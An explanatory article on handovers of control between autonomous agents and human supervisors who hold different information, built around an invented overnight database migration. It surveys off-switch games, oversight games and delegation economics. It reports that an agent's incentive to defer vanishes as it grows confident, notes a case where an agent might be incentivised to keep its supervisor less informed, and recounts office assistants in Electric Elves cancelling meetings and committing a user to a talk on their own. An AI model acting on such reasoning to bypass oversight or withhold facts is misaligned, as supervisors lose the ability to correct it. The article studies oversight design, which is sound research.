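# Handover of control between autonomous agents and human supervisors who hold different information

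## What a handover of control is and why the two sides know different things

A handover is the transfer of control over a task in progress, either from an automated agent to the person supervising it or from that person back to the agent. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as a car that steers itself, an aircraft's autopilot, a warehouse robot or a software assistant that edits files and runs programs. The supervisor is the person entitled to direct, stop or replace the agent. Handovers are difficult largely because one side must continue the other's work while each has private information, meaning knowledge about the task that the other lacks.

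A handover can move control, authority or responsibility without moving the other two, although everyday speech treats them as the same thing. Control is determining what happens next in the task. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision, whoever carries out the actions. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. The three were split between the software and the safety driver at the wheel in 2018, when an automated test car that Uber was operating in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) puts the operator's complacency and the controllability of the car at the core of the accident investigation. The software had control because it was choosing the speed and the path. The driver had the authority to override it at any moment but did not do so in time.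 Criminal responsibility fell on her. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Designers of such systems try to keep ability, authority and responsibility in proportion, so that no one is responsible for a decision they have no authority to make, or has authority over something they are unable to do. Handovers make this difficult because ability depends on time and information as well as skill. A supervisor who takes over with ten seconds to act and no idea what the agent has been doing has full authority but very little ability.

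### A database move at night

In an invented example, a company has a software agent move its customer database to a new server overnight. The agent must copy the tables, point the company's applications at the new server and then erase the old one. Customer records are unavailable until the copying ends. At three in the morning, with four hours of copying left, the agent finds in the logs that the last backup failed. Its supervisor, an engineer who started the job at ten and went to bed, does not know about the failure. She never told the agent that an audit starts at eight and that the auditors will want to open customer records, because the job should have been over by then.

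Each side would act sensibly on what it knows and get a bad result. The agent would pause for three hours to make a fresh backup and finish the job at ten, two hours into the audit. The supervisor would let the job run. It would end at seven with the old server erased, and the company would start its audit with only one copy of its customer records. Anyone who had both facts would see that it is better to keep copying until seven, leave the old server alone, and make the backup after the auditors leave.

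Control could change sides in several ways that night. The agent could send a takeover request, a signal asking the supervisor to assume control. The supervisor could wake at four, remember the audit and step in uninvited. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and distinguishes interrupting, which pauses or stops the agent, from taking over, which means working in the task environment oneself. If the supervisor only interrupted, the database migration would stop, and a half-copied table would sit on the new server until somebody took over. The two sides could also have scheduled the transfer, say for six o'clock, so that she could switch the applications across by hand. Scheduling a handover avoids surprise and leaves time to prepare.

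The supervisor may then return control to the agent in another handover, and this time the agent lacks information. If she renamed a table by hand while she was in charge, the agent resumes with a plan that refers to the old name.

The right to start a transfer is a form of authority. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis from North Carolina State University, calls it invocation authority and notes that it can belong to the human operator, the computer or both, with each side suggesting transfers for the other to approve. In the database case, the supervisor can make the agent stop, but the agent can only ask her to wake up, so it needs a fallback in case nobody takes over.

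### Where the difference in knowledge comes from

The two sides know different things partly because they observe different things. The agent reads logs, error messages and disk usage, while the supervisor reads her email and talks to the finance department, so she can learn things that aren't in the logs, such as the date of an audit.

Memory widens the gap between the two sides. By three o'clock the agent has taken several hundred steps, including a few workarounds that make sense only to someone who saw the errors behind them. The supervisor remembers other things, such as why the company abandoned the same move last year. Feng and colleagues recommend letting people inspect and edit an agent's memory, partly to address this asymmetry. The supervisor could then read about the failed backup and add a note about the audit.

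Purpose is harder to transmit because people rarely state it. The agent has been told to move the database tonight, but only the supervisor knows why tonight was chosen. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that users often state the outcome they want far more explicitly than who may decide what along the way. Someone may be happy for an agent to gather information but still expect to make the consequential choices. Erasing a server is plausibly one of those choices, but the instruction doesn't identify it as one.

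Some of what each side knows is also out of date. The agent knows the current state of the migration, but the supervisor's information about it is five hours old, from ten in the evening. The agent's information about what the supervisor wants is just as old, and only the supervisor knows what they want now.

Telling each side to share what it knows does not solve this, because neither fact looks worth sharing on its own. The agent sees the failed backup as a routine fault with a routine repair, and the supervisor sees no connection between the audit and a job that ends at seven. The audit becomes relevant because the backup failed, and it makes that failure more serious. Each side would therefore need some of the other's information to recognize which of its own is relevant.

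### Levels of automation

How much the supervisor knows at the moment of transfer depends heavily on how much the agent was doing alone. The standard way of describing this comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. In its familiar form their scale has ten levels:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
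2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

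The small step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of a supervisor's silence. If the agent needs her approval to erase the old server, it can't do so while she is asleep, but if she only has ten minutes to veto the erasure and sleeps through them, the agent goes ahead. From level 7 upwards, the agent's private information accumulates because the supervisor learns of its actions afterwards or not at all.

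A single scale can't show that one system may work at different levels of automation for different parts of its task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The database agent might work at a high level when it reads logs and copies tables, and at a low level when it decides what to erase. A handover can also cover only part of the task, so the supervisor can take over the decision about the old server while the agent keeps copying.

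Neither scheme specifies which side is well placed to decide. At level 5, a person makes the decision but may know less about the case than the agent that is asking. The same problem arises with every approval prompt, a request that the supervisor allow a specific action before the agent performs it.

### What a person needs in order to take over

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the field its usual account of situation awareness, or "knowing what is going on." It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, understanding what they mean for the goal, and anticipating what comes next. For a supervisor woken by the takeover request, perceiving means reading in the log that the backup job ended with an error. Understanding means realizing that the company has nothing to restore from, and anticipating means working out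 that the agent will erase the old server at seven. Reading the log line takes her a second or two, but understanding and anticipating depend on knowing the job's remaining steps, which she may not have thought about since ten.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation undermines this kind of readiness. Bainbridge observes that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to mean abnormal conditions. The operator must then step in when something has already gone wrong, and at that moment needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

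Automation takes away the practice that supervisors need to stay skilled at manual control. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The unpracticed operator then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Knowledge also fades without use, and classroom theory does not stick without exercises. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. The same worry applies to a supervisor who has never moved a database by hand.

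She added that what operators know about the current state of the process is mostly conclusions and predictions drawn from the raw readings, and these take time to form. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to take over in a hurry has minimal information to act on, however good the display.

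Watching the automation does not keep a person ready to take over either. According to Bainbridge, nobody can pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, and operators told to keep a written log can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes the decisions because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the person cannot check them as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates a related point, that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having very high responsibility and very little to do.

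Bainbridge based her argument on process plants and flight decks and cited other people's studies, but she took no measurements of her own, so the size of the loss in awareness and skill has to be measured separately. She also saw that the problem is mild when stopping is simple and does little harm, because the system should then shut itself down, and when alarms are frequent, because operators then get practice in their ordinary work. Her argument is strongest where failures are rare and stopping does serious harm, which led her to suggest that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. The database move falls between these cases, because the agent can stop at any time, but a half-moved database would be a problem at eight o'clock.

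### The steps of a handover, and what the sides can disagree about

A complete handover runs roughly as follows.

1. One side finds a reason to transfer control.
2. It signals this, through a takeover request or a command to stop.
3. The side in control brings the task to a point where the other can pick it up.
4. The two sides exchange what they know about the state of the task and its purpose.
5. They settle what should happen next.
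6. Control switches, and both sides know that it has.
7. The side now in control acts and checks that the task responds as expected.
8. If control later returns, an account of what changed in the meantime goes with it.

Mirsky and colleagues list the agent's initial options as acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. The agent has to choose among them while allowing for slow replies and for actions already under way. Those unfinished actions complicate the third step. Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how a system can safely undo recent work after a takeover. Emergencies also change the order of the steps. When a car's automation disengages two seconds from a stopped lorry, control switches first and the explanation comes afterwards, if at all. A handover can also go through every step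 and still fail. Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing a decision up to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

Even after exchanging reports, the two sides may disagree about the facts. For example, the supervisor's dashboard may still show Sunday's successful backup, while the agent's log records that last night's failed. They may also agree on the facts but disagree about the plan, as when the supervisor wants to copy first and the agent plans to do the backup first. Or they may disagree about which commands are in force. Suppose the supervisor told the agent at eleven to erase nothing without her word, and at one a colleague with access to the same job told it to finish everything by morning. Data about the servers can't settle whether the colleague's instruction replaced hers.

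Each kind of dispute needs a different remedy. Mirsky and colleagues prescribe inquiry when a fact is uncertain, deliberation when proposals compete, and negotiation when interests conflict. A dispute over commands needs a record of who issued what and when, and a rule about whose authority prevails. Confusing these disputes wastes time, which is usually short during a handover. For example, two sides can argue at length about whether to back up first when they actually differ because one of them believes a backup already exists.

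## Who should decide when each side knows something the other does not

In the database example, the agent knows that the backup failed and the supervisor knows about the audit. If they can't share these facts in time, one of them has to decide without knowing what the other knows. Each knows more about something, so "whoever knows more should decide" doesn't settle which of them should. Game theorists have studied the case in which both sides want the same result and differ only in what they know, and economists have studied the harder case in which the better-informed side also wants something slightly different.

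### An agent that is unsure what its supervisor wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot's only aim is the best result for her. It is considering an action worth U to her, but only she knows the value of U, which may be negative. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

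As an example with invented numbers, suppose the database agent finds a folder of old exports. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its supervisor would be glad to see the folder deleted, which would make deletion worth 10, and a 30% chance that she still needs it, which would make deletion worth −20. Deleting the folder at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, 6 more than deleting at once, because she will say no if she still needs the folder and yes otherwise.

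The general formula for the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best option, is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the benefit from actions the person allows, and the second is the harm from actions she blocks. In the folder example, these are 7 and 6. Neither term can be negative, so consulting a rational person never makes things worse, and it strictly helps whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Consulting her helps only because her choice depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give the robot a weighted average of 0 and the expected value of U, and it would do at least as well by choosing the better option itself.

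The robot's incentive to ask weakens as it becomes surer of what its supervisor wants, so fewer human mistakes are enough to remove it. At 70% confidence, the agent with the folder should ask even if its supervisor gives the wrong answer in up to 46% of cases. At 95% confidence, deleting at once is worth 8.5 and asking an infallible supervisor is worth 9.5, so the agent should ask only if she is wrong less than about 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), point out that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful.

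In this game the person knows everything that matters, because she knows U. But the supervisor in the database example hasn't heard about a backup failure that affects the value of erasing the old server.

### When both sides hold private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same moves but gives the agent and the person each their own partial observation of a randomly chosen state of the world. The agent then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the person lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

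Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A person wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs system 1.0 or system 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained some code for the job. Legacy code works only on 1.0 and modern code only on 2.0, and only the agent knows which kind it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields 0. Running it yields:

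| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| System 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| System 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always waits for permission. On system 1.0, the person faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses and they get 0. On system 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages +2, so she approves. Each system occurs half the time, so always waiting yields an average of 1.

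The agent and its supervisor do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The supervisor still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well when the two sides can't talk.

All of the improvement comes from the legacy code. When the agent asks about legacy code, the supervisor gives the wrong answer on both systems. She refuses it on 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on 2.0, where it fails. Her reasoning is sound, but she can't see which code she is judging. Asking about legacy code yields −0.5 on average, while running it without asking yields +1.

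If either side told the other what it had observed, they could run the code only in the two good cases, and the average from the table would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the agent says "legacy" or "modern," the person can make every decision herself, and if she tells it her system version, the agent never needs to ask. As long as the two share a goal and one of them can report in full, they lose nothing by giving the decision to either side, so they can choose who decides on other grounds, such as who will have to answer for the result.

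Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make every decision with no loss of value if it knows everything relevant that the other side knows. The other side's observation is then redundant, meaning that it would add nothing to what the decider knows about the state of the world, even if the decider doesn't know the full state. In the original off-switch game, the robot's observation is redundant, so the robot can always wait for the human's decision without losing value. In the database example, neither side's observation is redundant.

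### Why more information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues construct counterexamples showing that an agent should not always ask more often when its supervisor knows more, or when the agent itself knows less, although these results might suggest both.

One variant of the File Deletion Game has three systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A yields +1, −2 and +3 on the three systems, and type B yields −5, +3 and +3. Suppose the person can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. The agent should then always ask, and she should approve only on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can also approve on 1.1 while still refusing on 1.0, which avoids the −5. The agent should then stop asking about type A, because asking would change the outcome only on 1.0, where she would refuse code worth +1. With more information, she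 makes fewer of the decisions, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

In another example, an agent offers to fix all the bugs in a program. For a novice programmer, the fix is worth 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2, because the agent sometimes introduces new bugs. Only the programmer knows her skill level. An agent that can tell the three cases apart should ask when there are few or some bugs and go ahead when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many," it should ask only when there are few. It then goes ahead in a case where an expert would have refused, and the average payoff drops from 11/6 to 5/3. A designer who withholds data from an agent to make it more deferential could therefore make it less deferential.

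Limited communication can have the same effect. Suppose an agent may face three situations, two rare with high stakes and one common with low stakes. If it can't send any message, it should always ask the person. If it can send one of two signals, as with a two-colour status light, it should use them to tell her which rare situation has come up, and handle the common one without her. With three signals, it can identify every situation and can again ask every time. Garber and colleagues show that adding a single signal can reduce how often the agent asks from every case to an arbitrarily small share of cases.

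The reversals occur partly because a request for permission itself conveys information. If an agent asks only about modern code, the person can infer from a request that the code is modern. When either side's knowledge changes, the most useful information for a request to convey changes too. But the reversals also occur when the person infers nothing from being asked. The more basic reason is that new information lets the agent and the person choose a better set of cases in which to act, which may require more questions or fewer.

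In all of these examples, the better-informed pair does better, even when the agent asks less. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves its supervisor. The examples show only that reversals can happen. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in the real world, so the examples don't justify withholding information from supervisors.

### Costly questions, imperfect people and repeated decisions

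Garber and colleagues assume that the two sides have the same goal, that asking carries no penalty, that the person is rational and that the game lasts one round. Each assumption affects how far the results apply to a working system.

In the File Deletion Game, running modern code without asking has an average payoff of 0, the same as dropping it. Asking raises the average to 2.5, because half the time the person approves code worth 5. The agent should therefore ask if the burden of answering reduces the payoff by less than 2.5, and otherwise drop the code. The reduction might well be larger than that if the question wakes the supervisor at night.

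A rational person in these games works out what the agent's request implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores what the agent's choice to ask implies, which they regard as more realistic. In the File Deletion Game this makes no difference, since she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0 anyway. In other games, giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, because she acts on it without allowing for what the agent already knows. An agent trying to help her could then have an incentive to keep her less informed. Full rationality is also hard to achieve, because finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

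Real supervision usually involves a long series of decisions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the original off-switch game to this setting. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses to "play" or "ask," while the person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee." She can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati deliberately prevent her from overruling an agent that doesn't ask, to isolate the agent's incentives to defer.

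Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the person can't be worse off for it. The main condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that whenever a player gains by changing its own policy, a shared quantity called the potential rises by the same amount. Each player's long-run value equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy. If the agent gains by asking less, the potential rises, and so does the person's value unless her extra term, which depends on the agent's policy, falls by more. A further assumption, roughly that asking is a burden, rules this out. Overman and Bayati say that a designer should build these conditions into the costs and penalties, so the guarantee covers only systems in which the designer has succeeded.

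They also ran two experiments. In the first, they put lava in the path of a grid-world agent that had trained without it. The simulated human knew nothing about the agent's goal and, when she intervened, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The two learned independently, and near the lava the agent learned to ask and the human learned to oversee. The agent completed its task and never entered the lava. The second experiment used office and household tasks with incomplete instructions, where a careless agent might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the human, and training reduced safety violations. No real supervisor took part in either experiment. Both players see the same state, so the game is a repeated version of the off-switch game without the private information that makes handovers difficult.

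### When the two sides want different things

A software agent can have a different goal from its supervisor, for instance if its developers rewarded it for finishing jobs and she would rather it left a doubtful one unfinished. Economists have studied the same conflict between bosses and subordinates. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows little about the options, she will approve whatever he proposes for fear of picking something worse, which gives him the real authority.

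In their model the boss finds out what the available projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her and his favourite is worth αB to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his choices suit her. Leaving out the cost of finding out, her expected value is

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the decision, and
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if she delegates it.

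If E and e are the same in both cases, keeping the decision is worth E·e·(1 − α)·B more than delegating it. Formal authority therefore matters only when both sides are informed. For example, with B = 100, α = 0.6, E = 0.3 and e = 0.5, keeping the decision is worth 51 and delegating it is worth 45.

But E and e depend on who holds the authority. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so delegation raises his effort and lowers hers. If e rose to 0.8 and E fell to 0.2, delegation would be worth 52, and the boss would also do less work. The paper's central trade-off is between the subordinate's initiative and the boss's control.

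Authority also affects what the subordinate tells his boss. Suppose he has information that would make her investigation easier, and that her favourite project is worth a fraction β as much to him as his own favourite. Aghion and Tirole show that, if she keeps the authority, he gains from informing her only when β is greater than e. Otherwise he does better to keep quiet and hope that she approves his proposal. He has no such reason to keep quiet if she can't overrule him, so keeping the final say can deprive her of information she needs to decide well.

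Not all of this carries over to software, because an agent doesn't investigate less when it expects a veto unless its training has taught it to. Rubber-stamping can carry over, since it requires only a supervisor who knows little and an agent whose goals suit her reasonably well. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A supervisor who first hears of a plan from an approval prompt is in much the same position. Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate starts without permission and the boss can stop him later at a cost, so she steps in only when a lot is at stake. This is close to the levels of automation at which the agent acts first and informs the supervisor afterwards.

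A supervisor who knows less than her agent can delegate the decision, or keep it and ask the agent for a report. Dessein (2002) compares these options in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* and finds that she should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

A standard textbook case shows why. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from his article.) Suppose the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of the night to spend checking copied tables. The agent knows this number, while the supervisor considers every value equally likely. The agent always prefers a value higher than the right one by a fixed amount, called its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the value it prefers.

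With a bias of 0.1, the supervisor's loss from delegating is 0.1² = 0.010. If she keeps the decision and asks the agent for the number it sees, she can't correct the answer by subtracting 0.1, because the agent would expect that and add more. The most informative report she can rely on is a choice between "low" and "high," divided at 0.3. She responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An agent that sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to shift the dividing line. Her average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.031, about three times the loss from delegating.

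With a bias of 0.3, the supervisor cannot believe any report from the agent. She ignores it, chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12, or 0.083, on average. She would lose 0.090 by delegating, so she should keep the decision. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29. Below that, she should delegate, because she loses less from the agent's small, constant error than from deciding on the basis of a vague report.

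Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. That counts against routine approval prompts, which are a form of veto. However, the worked example leaves out much of the reason people want a veto over software. In the example, the supervisor knows exactly how biased the agent is, the agent is never wrong about the facts, and the worst possible loss is small. She can't count on any of these conditions when the decision is whether to erase the only good copy of a database.

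### Deferring to a supervisor who knows less

In the File Deletion Game, an agent that always waits gives up three quarters of a point per job. A designer might still want it to wait, because the payoff table could be wrong. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about, since most formal payoff functions can't express complicated preferences. The policy that scores best on the table may therefore not be the best one for that person. An agent with a faulty table is unlikely to notice the fault, and will be just as confident in the cases the table gets wrong. If it lets people stop it only when its own calculation favours that, they are protected only from the mistakes it suspects it might make. The agent's incentive to defer in the original off-switch game has the same weakness, because it shrinks to nothing as the agent becomes certain,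 whether or not the agent is right.

Always waiting for the person can prevent a large loss in exchange for a small reduction in score. When the code is legacy code, asking yields 1.5 points less than running it. Suppose running it might also do 1,000 points of damage that the agent's table leaves out, and that the person would spot the danger and refuse. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of that damage exceeds about 0.15%. The designer can do this calculation, but the agent can't, because the damage isn't in its table.

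A human supervisor may not spot the danger. She is wrong about both systems when asked about legacy code, and a toddler with an off switch would not protect anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent that is certain of what a person wants should let her decide only if she is perfectly rational. If the agent is also right about what she wants, deferring to her only allows her mistakes to take effect.

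This reply is less damaging than it looks, because the person's mistakes in the File Deletion Game come from missing a fact that the agent has. If the agent tells her which code it holds and then waits, she makes every decision and the pair still averages the full 2 points. The agent should therefore report what it knows, and it has little reason to act without her while there is time to report and she can understand what it says.

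When the agent has no time to explain, or the supervisor can't follow the explanation, a lot depends on whether stopping is safe. The original off-switch game assigns a value of 0 to switching off, and the File Deletion Game does the same for not running the code, so a wrong refusal only misses an opportunity. This fits the old server in the database example. If the supervisor mistakenly forbids the agent to erase it, obeying only wastes some disk space. But stopping can do harm when a car is in fast traffic or a database move is halfway through a table. A designer who wants such systems to always obey a command to stop must first make stopping safe.

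## When the agent should hand over and when the supervisor should step in

Even if the supervisor is the better judge of a question, she may take too long to answer it. When the agent in the database example finds the failed backup at three in the morning, its supervisor might reply in two minutes or sleep until seven. So when the agent asks for help, it also has to plan what it will do if no answer comes. A supervisor who is watching the agent has a similar problem in deciding whether to step in. The agent may be about to correct its own mistake, and interrupting it takes her time and can make things worse.

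### Why a single transfer can fail

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe a problem with handing over decisions in Electric Elves, a system of office assistants that their research group at the University of Southern California used every day. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker and order lunch. Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to pass on. When it passed one on, it waited until the user replied, however long that took, while the other attendees waited in the meeting room.

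The researchers then had Friday decide for itself if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another signed Tambe up for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its learned rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

In these one-shot transfers, the agent either handed the decision over for good or took it back at a fixed moment, whether or not it was fit to make it. Five minutes was also a poor limit for most requests. Users took about five minutes to reply at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. If replies come at a constant rate with an average wait of an hour, only 8% of users will have answered within five minutes.

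Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for the agent deciding and D for a change that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the person, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone," and HDA means "ask, buy some time if there is no reply, and decide alone if there is still none." Scerri and colleagues score each strategy on four things:

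- how good each side's decision is likely to be
- how likely each side is to respond by a given time
- what the delay costs everyone involved
- what it costs to buy time, and how much time that buys

The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected value. The revised Friday did this with a Markov decision process, a method of planning when the results of actions are uncertain. It made thousands of such choices over several months, and its designers report that the choices were consistently sensible. Users also asked for a way to overrule the calculation, so the designers let them forbid particular actions or require the agent to consult them.

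### Asking or acting

Suppose the database agent must decide what to do about the backup before it can continue. In this invented example, its own choice is worth 0.70 on average, its supervisor's is worth 0.95, and each minute of waiting reduces the value by 0.02. If she takes m minutes to reply on average, asking her is worth 0.95 − 0.02m, which is more than 0.70 if m is less than 12.5. Asking is worth 0.85 if she takes five minutes on average, but −0.25 if she takes an hour, in which case the agent should act alone.

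The value of 0.95 assumes that the agent includes the failed backup in its request. A supervisor who lacks the agent's information can reason well and still make the wrong choice, as the File Deletion Game showed. The calculation also leaves out the burden on the supervisor of being woken, which the designer could subtract as a fixed amount.

It might seem prudent to add a deadline, so that the agent asks, waits T minutes and then acts alone. If replies come at a constant rate, the gain over acting at once is

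(0.25 − 0.02m) × (1 − e^(−T/m)).

The first factor is what the agent gains from asking if it waits as long as necessary, and it doesn't depend on T. The second is the chance that the supervisor replies before the deadline. With an average reply time of five minutes, the first factor is 0.15, so a five-minute deadline yields a gain of 0.095 and having no deadline yields the full 0.15. With an average of 20 minutes, the first factor is −0.15, so any wait makes things worse. The agent should therefore wait indefinitely when the first factor is positive and not ask at all when it is negative.

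If replies come at a constant rate, the expected remaining wait after ten minutes without an answer is the same as it was at the start, so if the agent was right to ask, it is still right to wait. Scerri and colleagues prove a general form of this result, which requires that the reply rate stays constant and that the harm from delay doesn't grow at an increasing rate.

A deadline does help when the supervisor's silence is evidence about how long she will take to reply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she is at her desk, where she takes five minutes to reply on average, and a 20% chance that she is asleep and won't reply for four hours. Waiting indefinitely is now worth −0.09, because a four-hour wait loses so much value. The best plan is to wait about nine minutes for a reply and then act without one, which is worth 0.76. If she hasn't replied by then, the chance that she is at her desk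 has fallen from 80% to 40%, and the expected gain from waiting another minute is no greater than the expected loss.

Taking the decision back also helps when delay becomes more harmful. If the average reply takes ten minutes, each minute of waiting has about a one in ten chance of gaining 0.25, so it is worth about 0.025. The agent should wait while each minute of delay loses 0.02 and take the decision back when the loss rises past 0.025, for instance because the audit is getting close. The harm from delay rose this way in Electric Elves, where people grew more annoyed the longer they sat in the meeting room, so Scerri and colleagues predicted that most good strategies there would end with Friday deciding. Their model also explains why the five-minute limit worked well when Friday's judgement was about as good as the user's, and badly when an important meeting made the user's judgement worth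 ten times as much.

### Buying time

An agent can often reduce what it loses by waiting. Suppose the database agent can, by giving up 0.05, rearrange its work so that it has something useful to do for the next hour. It then loses nothing more by waiting during that hour, and acts alone if no reply has come by the end. A supervisor who takes 20 minutes on average to reply was previously too slow to be worth asking, but she now has a 95% chance of replying in time, which makes asking worth 0.19 more than acting at once.

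Getting extra time isn't worthwhile if she usually replies within a minute, because it would save only about 0.02, or if she takes ten hours on average, because she would probably still not have replied by the end of the hour. Scerri and colleagues also find in their model that extra time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low.

In the original database example, the agent can give the supervisor time to answer with almost no delay to its own work. The failed backup doesn't matter until seven, when the agent is due to erase the old server, and the copying has to be done anyway. The agent can send its question at three and carry on copying, which gives the supervisor four hours to answer. If she hasn't replied by seven, the agent can leave the old server alone. An agent that asks as soon as it foresees a question, instead of when it needs the answer, avoids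 most of the delay caused by waiting.

### When the agent's reliability changes

The value of the agent's own choice won't stay at 0.70 if its mistakes lead to more mistakes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coding agent working on Microsoft's Azure tools for Java. The agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a login step for installing packages was missing, although it had already inspected a file containing that step. After the first error, the supervisor has to choose whether to take over, check the agent's claims more closely or leave it alone.

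Yan and colleagues model such errors with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Suppose an agent normally makes one error every ten hours, and each error adds 0.3 errors per hour to the rate, an increase that halves every hour. Two errors in quick succession raise the rate from 0.1 to 0.7 per hour. After three hours without another error, the rate falls below 0.2.

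Yan and colleagues' rule for transferring control weighs the progress of the project against human work, checking, switching and unpredictable results. They use a learning program instead of a formula. It finds the rule by trial and error in a simulation, using the times of past errors. In a typical simulated run, the supervisor becomes more likely to take over after a burst of errors. During quiet periods, she checks less and becomes more likely to hand control back. The program sets how likely a switch is over a period of time, not the exact moment, so Yan and colleagues leave emergencies to a separate override.

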